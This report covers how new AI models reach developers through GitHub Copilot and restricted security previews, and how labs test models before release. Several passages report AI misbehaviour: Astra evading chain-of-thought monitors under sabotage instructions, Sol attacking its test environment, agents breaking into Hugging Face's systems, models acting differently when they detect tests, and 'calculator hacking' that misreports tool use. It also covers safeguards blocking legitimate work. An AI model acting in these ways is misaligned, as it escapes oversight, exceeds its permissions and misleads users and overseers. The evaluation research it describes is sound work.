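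GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, published on 29 July, reversed the rule for businesses. Generally available models would now be on unless an administrator turned them off. Customers had 28 days to review their settings before the change, and they could opt out of default enablement entirely with a single control.

Enforcement began on 26 August and, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*, would reach different enterprises at different times up to 1 September. The policy covered existing models as well as new ones. A company that had never changed its model settings could therefore go automatically from the base model alone to most of Copilot's generally available models within a week.

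GitHub kept every explicit choice, so a model that an administrator had blocked stayed blocked. It set models that nobody had configured to "Delegate to default policy", which follows the customer's general setting. If an administrator turns that setting off, all models in this state are turned off too.

The default never applies to previews, to open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3, or to models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, such as Claude Fable 5. If an enterprise accepts only models that keep data in a chosen region or comply with FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, GitHub also leaves off models that don't meet that requirement.

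The GA label indicates what support an administrator can expect, and since 26 August it has also helped determine whether a model turns on without the administrator's involvement. When GitHub announces a model as "now available" without the label, a cautious administrator has to look up its status.

#### The case for turning models on

GitHub's main argument is that users get the latest models without waiting for an administrator. This matters because GitHub adds models often, with at least thirteen added to Copilot between 1 September and 17 November 2026, more than one a week. Few companies could review each of them properly, and under the old rule an administrator too busy to act was in effect refusing them all.

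Retirements strengthen the argument for turning on new models by default. In *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (1 May 2026), GitHub gave customers one month to move to other models and warned that administrators might have to enable the replacements first. If they didn't, their developers would lose the old model and have no access to its suggested successor.

#### The case for leaving them off

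The opposing argument is that a company should decide for itself which systems process its code. An administrator who doesn't respond to a notice may approve, but may also not have read it or may still be conducting a review. GitHub acknowledged this problem when it began enforcement, and was considering requiring every customer to choose a general setting so that each policy would reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one".

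New models can also behave differently in a company's workflows and can raise costs, because customers pay for usage at the provider's price. GitHub suggests piloting new features with a subset of users before a broader rollout. A company that wants to pilot models the same way now has to turn off the default or block each new model before it arrives.

Data retention is the clearest reason to require consent, and here GitHub does require it. When Fable 5 arrived in June, GitHub (2026) explained that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run classifiers that detect harmful use. Other Claude models in Copilot had no such requirement. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default, and administrators who enabled it were treated as having acknowledged the retention. GitHub did the same when it added Fable 5.1 in September. A day after Fable 5's release, Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT)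 has restricted employees from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had restricted its own employees' use of the model in Copilot because of the data retention.

The default is easiest to defend when a new model replaces an older one from the same lab on the same data terms, and harder to defend when the model has had no public preview. In August 2025 a company's developers could use GPT-5, then labelled a preview, only if an administrator had turned it on. Thirteen months later they could use Astra, labelled generally available (GA), a day after OpenAI released it, without any decision by their employer. GitHub then announced a similar default for Copilot features in September, and later began to enforce that too, according to a notice listed on GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*.

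### When Copilot chooses the model

Developers can also let Copilot choose the model by selecting "Auto" in the menu. GitHub made this feature generally available in Visual Studio Code on 10 December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). At first, Copilot chose based on which models had capacity, partly so that users would reach request limits less often. Its options included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though GitHub said the list would change.

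Since May 2026, Copilot has also considered the task when automatically selecting a model in VS Code. According to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026), the system first checks which models are available and reliable. It then assesses how much reasoning the request needs, how complex the code is, how hard a bug will be to diagnose and how many tools the model must coordinate. It sends easy requests to cheaper, faster models and hard ones to expensive reasoning models.

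Copilot generally avoids switching models mid-session. Providers store the parts of a conversation that a model has already processed, and a new model has to process them again at extra cost. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* explains that switching mid-session raised costs without improving quality enough to justify it. When this documentation appeared, only Visual Studio Code had task-based selection, while JetBrains' editors, Eclipse and Xcode used the simpler method based on health and availability.

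GitHub encourages people to use Auto, which selects a model for them. Paid subscribers get 10% off model costs when they use it, and enterprise administrators can make it the default for new conversations (*Enterprises can default to auto model selection*). Students can no longer choose GPT-5.3-Codex directly, because GitHub removed it from their model picker on 27 April 2026, but they can still get it through Auto (*Copilot Student GPT-5.3-Codex removal from model picker*, 2026). GitHub has since added Copilot Fusion, which chooses models and coordinates their work on a task.

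Auto respects administrators' policies, and developers can see which model answered, for example by hovering over a response in chat. But they may end up using a model they did not choose. Since 1 June 2026, individual subscribers who select Auto may receive answers from evaluation models, which GitHub may change without notice. Here too, people have to opt out, and GitHub's *Evaluation models in auto for individual plans* (2026) explains how. In May, Auto's list of nine models also included Raptor mini, which was still in public preview, but not GPT-5.5, which was already generally available.

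Auto could help when a host fails. GitHub's *EU* (2026) records that on 20 February 2026 users of GPT-5.1-Codex in Copilot saw errors on 4.5% of requests for almost four hours. Other models worked normally, and the outside company that provided the model fixed the problem. During such a fault, a system that checks model health could send new requests elsewhere, while developers who had chosen GPT-5.1-Codex themselves would have to notice the errors and switch. GitHub describes these health checks in terms of availability, errors and delays, so they would probably miss a model that responds promptly with worse code.

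Auto adds a step to investigating a complaint. When a user reports that Copilot got worse this week, one model might have changed, or Copilot might have begun sending the same kind of request to another model. Developers need the model name shown with each answer to tell which happened.

### One model on several tools and clouds

Large platforms often launch a lab's model on the same day as the lab, but access conditions differ between their products. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, Microsoft added it to its consumer Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the cloud service Azure AI Foundry and GitHub Copilot in what Winaero called a "synchronized deployment". Free users of the consumer Copilot could use GPT-5 immediately, while GitHub Copilot users needed a paid plan.

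The same model could also have different release labels in different products. On launch day GitHub (2025) declared GPT-5 generally available in GitHub Models, a service for experimenting with models and calling them from programs, while offering it in Copilot as a preview. A few weeks later, Moneypenny (2025) announced for Microsoft that GPT-5-Codex was generally available in Azure AI Foundry but in public preview in Copilot. At that point GitHub supported it only in Visual Studio Code. A team could have built its own tool on a fully supported GPT-5-Codex while its developers used the preview in their editors.

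A new model does not always reach every product on the same day. Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in GitHub Copilot on 9 November 2026, two days before Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced it for Copilot Cowork, which is for office work, and Copilot Studio, which is for building agents. Those products give the model different material to work with than GitHub Copilot does, including a company's files, meetings and chats.

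OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude agent both run inside Copilot as third-party agents. According to GitHub's documentation from around mid-2026, Auto chose among four GPT models for Codex and five Claude models for Anthropic's agent, whereas Copilot's own chat used models from several labs. The newest model Auto could use in Codex was GPT-5.4, although developers could already select GPT-5.5 from Copilot's main menu.

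Behind the menu, GitHub sends requests to several hosts, and their promises about customers' data vary. This is how GitHub described the arrangements in mid-2026:

| Host | Models in Copilot | Promise about prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and GitHub's Azure servers | GPT models | OpenAI has a zero data retention agreement with GitHub and does not train on business data |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude models | Amazon does not store or log them, or use them to train AWS models |
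| Anthropic | Claude models | Zero retention for generally available features, but not for some preview features or for Fable 5 |
| Google Cloud | Claude and Gemini models | For Gemini, no use of prompts or responses for training |
| Azure servers that GitHub and Microsoft manage | Kimi K2.7 Code | GitHub sends none to the model's developer |

Google's promise for Gemini covers training but not how long Google keeps a prompt. Anthropic's promise depends partly on release stage. Anthropic may retain data when Copilot uses one of Anthropic's preview features, such as a method for finding tools, even if the model is generally available. The choice of host also affects reliability, because a fault can affect a model on one cloud but not on another.

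Hosting can also differ by plan. For business customers, the models behind Copilot's inline suggestions, the grey text that completes a line of code, run on Azure. For people on the free and student plans, they run on Fireworks AI, a separate hosting company, so two developers using the same feature can send their code to different companies.

GitHub also keeps some data itself, depending on where developers use Copilot. According to Microsoft, GitHub does not retain business customers' prompts or suggestions from chat and code completion in an editor, but keeps them for 28 days when people use Copilot elsewhere. It keeps session logs from the coding agent for the life of the account. A company that approves a model based on its lab's retention terms would therefore still need to check where its developers plan to use it.

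Data handling for Fable 5.2 varies by customer, even though the model appears under one name in one menu. Most customers who enable it accept that Anthropic retains their data for its safety classifiers. GitHub (2026) offers some large customers an exemption until the end of 2026 and sends their requests to separate endpoints that retain no data. Anthropic needs retained data to run the classifiers in their usual form, so monitoring is presumably somewhat different for exempt customers. From 2027 these customers will have to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new system that combines automated safety monitoring with more control over how their data is kept, including the option to hold it in their own storage under their own encryption keys.

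## Limited previews for selected partners

A lab may hold a limited preview, in which only a few chosen organisations can use a model for days or weeks before it reaches any coding tool's menu. Labs held several in 2026, mostly because their newest models had become very good at finding security holes in software. Attackers could also use this skill, so labs wanted the people who repair the holes to start first.

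Google's Fairwind Program gives outside organisations early use of its security models. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists three kinds of partner: governments and their cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and health care, and companies whose technology many others build on. Partners may give access only to their security staff and must protect those accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication. Although access is limited, the programme started on 2 September with more than 650 partners.

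During the preview, the lab watches how people use the model and how its safeguards respond. It can look for attempts at misuse, legitimate requests that the safeguards block by mistake, and faults that its own testers missed. The lab then decides whether to admit more people. It usually requires better safeguards first, and since June 2026 the US government has sometimes influenced the decision.

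### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering.

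Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix important software. Eleven were launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which sells competing models. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected participants to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs from the outside and stage mock attacks on their systems. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though almost none of those clouds' customers had access to it.

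Anthropic would not give wider access to future models of the same strength until it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous answers. It planned to introduce these safeguards first with an upcoming Claude Opus model, which was weaker, so a failure would do less harm.

By 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck, since partners were finding them faster than people could deal with them. The count is good evidence of the model's ability to find flaws, but finding a flaw improves security only once it is repaired.

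In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general access and that, as far as it knew, no other lab had either. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) writes that Anthropic had pitched Fable as a safer version of Mythos. Within days of the release, Anthropic took Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government directive. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but an outsider could not have told from the post that they were a week away, because Anthropic alone set the condition for general access and judged when it had met it.

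### The June 2026 executive order

Mythos also drew the US government into decisions about early access. President Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. He signed a similar order on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary process with four parts:

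1. Agencies measure models' hacking skills with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A lab can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts.
3. If the model counts, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
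4. The lab and the government work together to select the partners that get early access.

The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing. Its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that writes faulty code or gives bad medical advice could fall outside the review.

The 30 days in the order come before release to partners, though news reports, including O'Brien's, often describe them as a period before public release. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. If a lab gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview for partners, developers would wait more than six weeks.

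Agencies had 60 days to design the process. Just before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, such as how a review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether participation was truly voluntary. The government met its 1 August deadline. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It also kept the testing metrics private, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished around 10 September.

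By the end of that month, Google was taking part in the process ahead of the wider release of Gemini 4 Argon, so labs were following rules that their customers could not read. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned in June that such secrecy would give the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

### GPT-5.6: a preview at the government's request

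The framework did not exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI opened its three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to what *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and it limited the launch at the government's request.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list of names. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration, roughly 20 of them, could use Sol. OpenAI had not named any of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the release with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, two days earlier. OpenAI offered the models through its API and its coding agent, Codex, while The Stack,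 citing Bloomberg, reported that the 20 partners connected through Amazon Bedrock.

OpenAI had already tested Sol heavily. In trials on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for prompts that would defeat the safeguards in many situations. It had less evidence about how those safeguards would affect ordinary work.

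OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited hacking requests. Classifiers also check each answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, a classifier warning can pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation, and OpenAI withholds the answer if that model judges it disallowed. A warning can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations. Any of these checks can produce false positives, because a defender trying to find out whether a flaw is dangerous starts with much the same requests as an attacker.

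OpenAI therefore wanted the preview to test whether the safeguards limited misuse and "whether legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". It planned to use partners' feedback to remove unnecessary blocks and delays before the wider release. Expert testers continued to attack the safeguards during the preview, but they could not have shown whether normal work was affected, because they were not doing routine programming.

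OpenAI accepted the government's request but objected to making such approval the "long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders, partners abroad and others who need them. It agreed because it considered a short preview the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it was helping the administration design a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to object, since it cannot sell a model to customers who are not allowed to use it. The wait was short, and GitHub added the GPT-5.6 family to Copilot in July.

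### The conditions for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

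On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It had also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

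Under OpenAI's rules, it could release a Critical model only with safeguards against two dangers.

- **Malicious users.** Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would have to be caught by classifiers or account reviews.
- **The model's own unauthorised actions.** OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises in which they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI built this test after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation.

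OpenAI's monitors for Astra rely partly on reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway because Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in its tests and because the evasion had appeared largely when testers asked for it. The case for release therefore depended more on how well Astra behaved in tests than on OpenAI's ability to monitor it.

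Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that Astra would go first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders, and to paying customers and API developers "in the coming days". But OpenAI's changelog dates the developer release to the same day, so the partner-only stage for ordinary programming was very short or never happened. OpenAI kept advanced security work limited to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

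The Critical rating still affected ordinary customers. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users might be able to review a paused task and continue it, but a task sent through the API would stop, so an agent left running overnight could halt hours before its developer noticed.

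### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), but was withholding it from the public for now (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that only a group of trusted cyber defenders could use the model, that Google was participating in the government's voluntary process, and that access would widen after more testing. Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan would be the first members of the public to get access, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Schenck also noted that Google had been strengthening the model against misuse and against distillation, in which a competitor trains a copy on the model's answers.

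Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced much wider access in a second *Gemini 4 Argon* post, opening the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoting Reuters, reported that subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan could use it immediately, although only the top plan included Argon in Google's coding tool, Antigravity.

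Google may have used the 13 days to fix weaknesses in the safeguards, wait for the government or improve the product, but it is hard to know which. Mills also relayed a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate. When a lab holds back a model "for more testing", outsiders cannot tell from the delay alone whether it is testing the model's safety, its quality or both.

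### One model in two tiers

All three labs now offer a model to the public with strict safeguards and to approved organisations with looser ones. Many safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so a provider can run one model for everybody and apply stricter or looser classifiers depending on which account sends the request. It can also give the looser version a separate name and endpoint, or train the two versions slightly differently.

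| Lab | General version | Version for approved organisations | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue access | The general version blocks advanced work such as writing exploits |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Fable declines high-risk requests or passes them to a Claude Opus model |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Argon through Fairwind | The Fairwind version lacks the cyber guardrails |
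| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | The Cyber version has looser limits on security work |

The evidence that the paired versions share a model varies. Reuters, as quoted by Slashdot, described the Fairwind model as a version of Argon. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported only that the two Flash models had the same technical foundation, so Google may have trained the Cyber version further. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal site mythos.one, relays Anthropic's description of Fable and Mythos as one model with different safeguards. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* also says that Mythos underlies Fable 5.1.

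Two tiers of access can make published test results misleading. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and said its cyber results came from the model with Daybreak Blue access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* repeated the score and explained that exploit creation was blocked for ordinary users. A security team that bought ordinary Astra because of that score would get a product that refuses much of the work the test measures.

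The arrangement also makes the public tier's safeguards more important, because an attacker who bypasses them gets something close to the restricted model without being vetted.

Restricted access began as a stage of release, and tiers have made it permanent. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access, with fewer blocks for approved security professionals, and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of those levels. The programme covers new models as Anthropic releases them. For security work, a customer's access to Claude now depends more on whether Anthropic has approved the customer than on how long a model has been out.

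### The dispute over selecting partners

The main argument for limited previews is that they give defenders time. Flynn calls this an "adaptation window", in which trusted organisations can strengthen their systems before attackers get the same abilities. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so withholding Mythos permanently would not have kept attackers from getting a similar model.

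The flaws that Glasswing's partners found support this argument for Mythos, which stayed restricted for months. The case is weaker for Argon, whose partners had thirteen days before the public release. That is enough time to find many flaws, but few partners could also have written and tested the fixes and got customers to install them. However, Argon's public version has cyber guardrails, so defenders may keep some advantage for as long as those work.

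Early access also helps only the partners and those who use the software they repair. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the strongest security tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members after its expansion. Anthropic therefore picks organisations whose repairs reach many others. If a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, every hospital that installs the update gets the fix, but a hospital with its own software still has to find the flaws in that software without the model.

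#### Favouritism

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the GPT-5.6 preview because government appointees were choosing which companies could use a new model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, according to O'Brien. The executive order partly addresses her objection, since it describes a voluntary process in which the lab helps select partners. But the administration did not publish the framework when it was finished, so excluded companies could not check whether officials had applied the same standard to their competitors.

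The secrecy may also favour large labs. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the rules. A large lab that has read the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a small lab that hasn't seen them has to guess. Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to justify, because a lab that knew the questions could train its model to stay just under the threshold. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure.

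Labs can favour some partners over others without any government involvement. When Google restricted an earlier security model to selected partners in July, it published no selection criteria, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted. Fairwind's three categories were an improvement, but Google still chooses among the many organisations that fit them.

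#### Small firms and foreign users

Small software companies have reason to worry when their largest competitors get a stronger model first. How much they lose depends on what partners may do with the model. Fairwind lets only security staff use its models, which makes it hard for a partner to build new products with them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6's partners more freedom because it wanted to see them do normal work, so they also got several weeks of better programming help. Anthropic has tried to include smaller groups by donating $4 million to open-source security organisations and letting open-source maintainers apply for access.

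Foreign users may wait even longer for access. According to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, almost eight weeks after the first partners were announced. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 with the US government's approval for "a set of US organizations", according to a notice on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A lab can include foreign defenders, as the June expansion of Glasswing to more than 15 countries shows, but it cannot promise them continued access because its own government may withdraw it.

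#### Testers who differ from the public

Selected partners also differ from the wider group of users. Most are large organisations with security teams, and they know the lab is interested in what they report. This makes them well placed to find serious faults that a casual user would miss or fail to describe. They are less likely to include students with odd homework questions, lone programmers who run an agent for two days, or small businesses that give up after an unexplained refusal without reporting it.

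The small number of partners matters most for OpenAI's question of how often GPT-5.6's safeguards block legitimate work. The answer depends on what people are working on, and about 20 partners can supply only a narrow sample. A preview like this can reveal that a particular kind of request triggers false alarms, which OpenAI can then fix, but it cannot give a reliable estimate of how often the public will encounter them. Two months after the GPT-5.6 preview began, OpenAI still expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to keep adjusting them once people were using the model.

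## What developers and outside evaluators can measure before release

Before a lab releases a model, it runs its own tests and often asks outside evaluators to run more. These tests can show what the model is able to do, for instance whether it can attack a browser. It is much harder to predict how often the model will misbehave once millions of people use it for ordinary work.

### What ordinary tests miss

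Labs test models on invented scenarios, prompts written by experts, and real prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. A failure on such a prompt proves that the failure is possible, but is weak evidence of how many users will encounter it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), gives three reasons why tests before release may not predict how a model behaves in use. The tests may leave out the situation that triggers a new fault. Testers favour hard or hostile prompts, so the failure rate in tests is not the rate in ordinary use. The model may also work out that someone is testing it and behave differently.

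Developers can measure how easily a model recognises tests by giving separate copies of it records of its work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. When this was done with GPT-5.2, the copies labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. They could identify the tests from exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`.

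A model that can identify a test when asked does not always do so unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. A low rate of deception in such a test may therefore partly reflect how the model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

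Some tests also use a different configuration from the one customers get. OpenAI (2026) said in August that outside evaluators sometimes test hacking skills with lowered safeguards, to measure what the model could do without them. Two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of such tests, so testing before release can itself carry risks.

### Simulating a release with old conversations

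Williams and colleagues tried a method they call deployment simulation. Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave before people use it, and already has conversations that people held with GPT-5.2. It proceeds in five steps:

1. It picks user messages at random from the old conversations, with identifying details removed, and keeps everything up to each message.
2. It gives each opening to GPT-5.4, which writes a new answer in place of GPT-5.2's.
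3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the AI grader that counts each kind, and records the rates as a forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

Real users wrote the prompts, so the prompts are typical and contain few signs of a test. On all three of the team's measures of test awareness, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. But the simulation stops after one answer, so it cannot show how a user and the new model would react to each other over a long conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

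The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly concerned dishonest conduct, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned or claiming to have finished work.

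#### How good the forecasts were

The team compared its method with two simpler ones, the Challenging Prompts and a forecast that every rate would match the previous model's.

Nine content categories across three upgrades gave 27 cases for comparing the simulation with the Challenging Prompts. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had produced no unsafe answers from any model and so could not show a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

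The forecast rates also correlated closely with the real ones (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs), and most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But the real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 incidents per 100,000 answers, for cases where the model reasoned that it was being tested, to 322 for invented facts. With a range that wide, any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will correlate well.

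The forecast that nothing would change does this too. The simulation scored better than that forecast on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 is the usual sign of a real difference). It scored better on eight of the eleven categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine that changed less. A lab cannot know in advance which categories will change that much, so it cannot use the simulation for those and last month's rate for the rest.

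The simulation was most wrong about "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the rate more than tripled when the simulation had predicted a steep fall. The team traced most of its large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live service. It suspects a problem in the software that generated the simulated answers, which it has since addressed.

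Calculator hacking provides the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found that the audit would have caught it before release. But this is only one success, and the fault was fairly common. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in early March, before the release. It improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later it corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The evidence for an advantage over the Challenging Prompts was weak with the March forecasts (p = 0.13), strong with the April ones (p = 0.006) and marginal after the corrections (p = 0.047).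 Only the March forecasts were made early enough to help OpenAI decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

#### Coding agents

All these results come from ChatGPT. The team excluded traffic from the API, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise, as well as employees' conversations and anything with a file attached. The 92% figure therefore does not measure how well the method works for a coding assistant.

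Coding agents are harder to simulate because they may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and each step depends on what the earlier ones returned or changed. Testers also cannot run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. A second model simulated the tools by generating a plausible response to each command. It could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool responses, and read network services without changing them. GPT-5.4 then tried to distinguish the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids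 and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the team replayed GPT-5.4 in this environment, the model misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. The team also forecast rates for GPT-5.5 but reported no comparison with its later behavior, so the most important check is missing for coding agents. The sample came from one company's staff, in sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, which it would rarely have for a customer.

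Outside evaluators can use the method with public data, but the forecasts are less accurate. The team repeated the chat study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. With WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. A coding platform could in principle run simulations on its own logs, but GitHub, for example, does not keep the prompts that business customers type into chat in an editor.

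### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams examined deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other things. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, is a regular evaluator.

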